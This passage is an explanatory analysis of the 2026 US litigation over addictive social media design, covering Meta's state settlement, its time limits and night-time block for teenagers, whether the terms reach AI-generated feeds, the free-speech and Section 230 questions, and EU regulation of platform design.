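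Causation was the most contested issue. K.G.M. had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her depression and other problems. Under California law, such a factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Meta argued that she had faced serious difficulties before she ever used social media. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that people can use it too much but that this differs from clinical addiction. A negligence claim doesn't depend on that distinction, since overuse can harm someone who doesn't meet the criteria for addiction.

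Bryce Martinez's lawsuit over ultra-processed food failed at this step because no single product among the 179 could plausibly have made the difference. K.G.M. had used a few apps for years, so the jury could more easily connect her problems to particular companies. Still, the verdict concerns one person and is not an estimate of Instagram's effect on teenagers in general. The appeals may not settle that either. If a higher court decides that Section 230 protects infinite scroll, it could overturn the verdict without reconsidering whether the feature harmed her.

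### The states' trial

The states did not have to show why any particular child became ill. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of breaking their consumer protection laws by designing features that drove excessive use and misleading the public about the risks. A group of 29 states accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the claims before trial, finding that the two sides disputed facts about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about its youngest users (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*).

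The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this damaged their wellbeing. Daily Journal reports that jurors also heard from a second whistleblower and the states' psychology expert. Mosseri had only begun testifying when the two sides reached a settlement on 26 August, and Mark Zuckerberg did not testify.

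Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Consumer protection laws can produce very large theoretical totals because they set a penalty for each violation. At California's maximum of $2,500, a million violations would cost $2.5 billion. Legal experts considered the $1.4 trillion figure unlikely, if not impossible, according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

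The main settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, and a separate one with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion over ten years. Meta admits no wrongdoing. Only about $12.7 billion is guaranteed, or $1.27 billion a year, 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Florida and New Mexico are the only states that did not join. New Mexico won a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta earlier in August, according to the privacy group EPIC. Florida's attorney general has promised to keep pursuing the company (Orlando Weekly).

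### What Meta agreed to change

The changes apply to users under 18. AEI, a think tank, notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that "teen users" include people whom Meta predicts to be 13 to 17, so giving a false birthday shouldn't be enough to escape the limits. The main terms differ in who has to act:

| Feature | Setting at the start | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
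| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | On | A parent |
| Block from midnight to 6 a.m. | On | A parent |
| Hidden like counts | On | A parent |
| Personalized feed | On | The teenager, or a parent |
| Autoplay | On | The teenager, or a parent |

Meta will also mute most notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days and from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. It will block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to Meta (2026), teenagers will see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and when their daily use reaches 60 and 90 minutes.

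Teenagers cannot override the time limit, though their families can. This makes it much stronger than Instagram's existing reminders to take a break, which teenagers can swipe away. But it still allows a lot of use. Ben and Carla, the examples in the previous section, both wanted to spend 60 minutes a day and spent 90. If they were teenagers who used only Instagram, the limit would never affect them.

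Direct messages don't count towards the limit. A teenager who spends three hours a day on Instagram, including 40 minutes on messages, has 2 hours 20 minutes of counted use and would lose only 20 minutes. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported an average of just under an hour a day on Instagram, so the limit will mainly affect unusually heavy users. The night-time block may matter more, because it can stop a session that would otherwise run until two in the morning, even if the person had used the app very little that day.

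The settings in the last two rows of the table will probably have less effect, because few people look for tools that limit their use, and a teenager who enjoys a personalized feed has no obvious reason to turn it off. Josh Golin, who runs the child safety group Fairplay, said in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) that the settlement should have turned recommendation algorithms off by default. Béjar made a related criticism, that limiting someone to two hours of cigarettes a day doesn't make the cigarettes any safer.

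Béjar had a higher opinion of the rules on age checks, which set targets for how often Meta may mistake minors for adults and require outside testing. An independent auditor will review compliance every year for five years, with access to Meta's systems, records and staff. The auditor will report to a committee of state attorneys general and publish summaries, and the courts can enforce the terms. But Béjar objects that the agreement lets Meta define harm. A company can follow every rule about time spent and notifications and still have users who wish they used its apps less.

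### Paying more if rivals join

A company that restricts its own app risks sending users to a competitor. Meta says that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, which is a convenient argument for Meta but a reasonable one. When adults left Facebook in the 2020 experiment, they spent about three quarters of the time they saved on other apps. If teenagers respond the same way, a limit that cuts Instagram use by 40 minutes would reduce total phone use by only about 10 minutes.

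The settlement is meant to solve this by withholding about $5.3 billion, or 30% of the total, unless TikTok and YouTube adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and also pay the states. Meta says each rival must match the $5.3 billion, which would bring the states another $15.9 billion if both joined, including Meta's withheld payment. Ortutay and Chan report that the rivals would split the matching payment, which would reduce the extra amount to $10.6 billion. Either way, the states have a strong financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. According to Reuters' *What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), Snap would also have to adopt similar measures.

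If the rivals join, Meta's own rules would also become stricter. The night-time block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily limit would become one hour per app. That would halve the permitted time for someone who uses only Instagram. Someone who divides their time equally between Instagram and Facebook would still have two hours, and could spend another hour each on TikTok and YouTube.

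Common rules could also help teenagers who stay online because their friends do. If everyone in a class loses access at 10 p.m., nobody misses much by going to bed. But the two strongest measures, the time limit and the night-time block, have the weakest guarantee. If TikTok and YouTube don't agree to them, Meta's commitment to both lasts only five years instead of ten, and Meta saves $5.3 billion.

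Clay Calvert, a legal scholar at AEI, told Scientific American that TikTok and YouTube have "every incentive" to join rather than face a lawsuit from the states. Both have already chosen to settle rather than face a jury. In the autumn of 2026, they, Meta and Snap settled with two teenagers whose cases were about to be tried together in Los Angeles (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). The terms are confidential, so they set no public standard for design. Because the cases settled, no second jury has yet tested the evidence.

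### Would the settlement cover a generated feed?

Neither Meta's list of terms nor the list in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) includes a rule specifically for AI-generated content or AI characters, or restricts what Meta's ranking systems may optimize. The settlement applies to generated media only where it appears in a product or feature that the terms cover.

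An AI-generated clip in Instagram's Reels would count towards the two-hour limit like any other clip. Vibes, Meta's feed of generated video, started in the separate Meta AI app, while the published limits apply to Facebook and Instagram. A teenager who had used up two hours on Instagram could apparently keep watching on Vibes. It is less clear whether conversations with AI characters on Instagram would count, because the limit exempts direct messages. The stated reason for the exemption is to keep teenagers in touch with friends and family, which hardly applies to a chatbot. Meta had suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, but it did so voluntarily.

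The non-personalized feed option also leaves a gap. It would stop Meta from selecting clips for a teenager based on that teenager's behaviour, but Meta could still train a video generator on everyone's watch time and show all teenagers the same highly engaging clips. Preventing that would require a rule about the training reward, such as one barring Meta from using watch time to train any generator for minors.

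### What had happened by December 2026

Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, although several early reports described the settlement as awaiting approval. Reuters reports that the non-personalized feed is due within four months of the settlement taking effect, most other measures within six months, and the main age checks within a year. Counting from 26 August, the first deadline falls in late December 2026 and the second, which appears to include the time limit, in late February 2027.

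As of early December, none of these deadlines had passed, and there was no evidence on whether the measures reduce compulsive use. Eisenstat, of the Cybersafety Research Center, told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips that it was too early to know whether the promised changes would happen. The center had recently audited dozens of platforms' safety tools and found that most fell short. Under the judgment, individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits, but they can't sue Meta for breaking the settlement.

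### Is a time limit a restriction on speech?

Meta agreed to these terms, so no court had to decide whether a government could impose them. They include default limits and night-time blocks of the kind that Gonzalez Rogers had said plaintiffs could not demand through product liability claims. A law requiring these measures would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects the right to read and watch as well as to speak.

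Opponents of such laws compare a feed to a newspaper's front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, but the majority expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether an algorithm that just shows people what they seem to like expresses anything. This reasoning suggests that a feed's claim to First Amendment protection weakens the more purely it optimizes engagement.

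Supporters reply that a time limit or an autoplay switch works the same way whatever the posts are about, so it regulates conduct. Courts have accepted this only in part:

- **California:** In September 2025 a federal appeals court let the state enforce most of a law restricting personalized feeds for minors without a parent's consent. It blocked the rule on hiding like counts, which it treated as a restriction on what platforms may display.
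- **Florida:** A state law bars children under 14 from platforms with features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. An appeals court let it take effect in November 2025 while the case continues, reasoning that it probably doesn't depend on the content of posts.
- **Virginia:** In February 2026 a federal judge blocked a law setting a default limit of one hour a day for users under 16, because it restricted too much lawful speech.

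The Virginia law is the closest of these to Meta's time limit, so states can't assume that courts will treat a time limit as regulating only conduct and not speech. The free-speech objection has some merit, since a teenager who reaches the limit loses access to news and political discussion as well as silly videos. It applies less to restrictions on autoplay, because someone who has to tap for the next clip can still watch all of them.

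Both legal defences apply differently to generated content. Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that somebody else provides, so a company whose own model made a clip has a weaker claim to that protection. The First Amendment might protect the clip as the company's own expression, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's chatbot replies as protected speech at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The judge also allowed a product liability claim to proceed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

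The two defences also conflict. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and therefore not protected by Section 230. Another appeals court disagreed the following year in a case about Facebook. A company that generates the content in its feed will find it harder than TikTok did to argue that the content comes from someone else.

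### The European route

European regulators can act without waiting for an injured user to sue. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to children and mental wellbeing. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to do so.

The Commission first used these powers against addictive design in 2024. TikTok Lite, an app TikTok had launched in France and Spain, gave people points for watching videos. The Commission opened an investigation in April, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU.

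In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that the design of TikTok's main app breaks the law. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommendation system. TikTok disputes the findings. The Commission has also been investigating Facebook and Instagram since May 2024, partly over whether they encourage addictive behaviour in children.

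These proposals would go further than the American settlement by changing the recommendation system for everyone. The settlement mostly leaves that system alone and restricts how long teenagers can use it. The European approach is therefore closer to what Béjar and Golin want, but the settlement's terms have fixed deadlines and a judge to enforce them.

The planned Digital Fairness Act would add consumer protection rules on addictive and manipulative design. The European Commission held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the law is unlikely to affect products for several years.

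It could still matter for generated media. The Digital Services Act's rules for platforms apply to services that spread users' content to the public. Clips that people make with a generator and post seem to count as users' content, but a clip that a company generates privately for one viewer may not. A consumer law could apply to both, because it would depend on how a business treats its customers, not on who supplied the content.

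### Did anyone show that the features cause harm?

The settlement ended the states' trial before the jury could decide, so it is not evidence that Meta's design harmed teenagers in general. A company might reasonably settle a case it thinks it could win to avoid a long trial and an unpredictable jury. Meta has consistently denied wrongdoing.

Sceptics can also cite a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which concluded in 2023 that the published studies did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Scientific American mentions evidence that young people who use social media in moderation have higher wellbeing than those who don't use it at all. This evidence counts against treating every hour of use as harmful, but it doesn't show that moderate use is beneficial, because teenagers who don't use social media may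 differ in other ways, such as having fewer friends.

This is a good objection to broad claims that social media caused a mental health crisis, but a weaker one to the lawsuits. Social media can have a small average effect and still severely harm some users, and K.G.M. had to prove that it had severely harmed her. The states' deception claims depended on what Meta knew and what it told the public, and their claims about children's data did not require proof of psychological harm.

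The new limits could produce better evidence because they end at 18. Researchers could compare people just before and just after their eighteenth birthdays, who should be alike in most other ways, and see whether total phone use, sleep and regret change when the limits end. The settlement creates an independent research foundation, and Meta must give it data from users who consent. The foundation would also need data from other apps, since Meta's records can't show whether a teenager who reached the limit went to sleep or opened TikTok.
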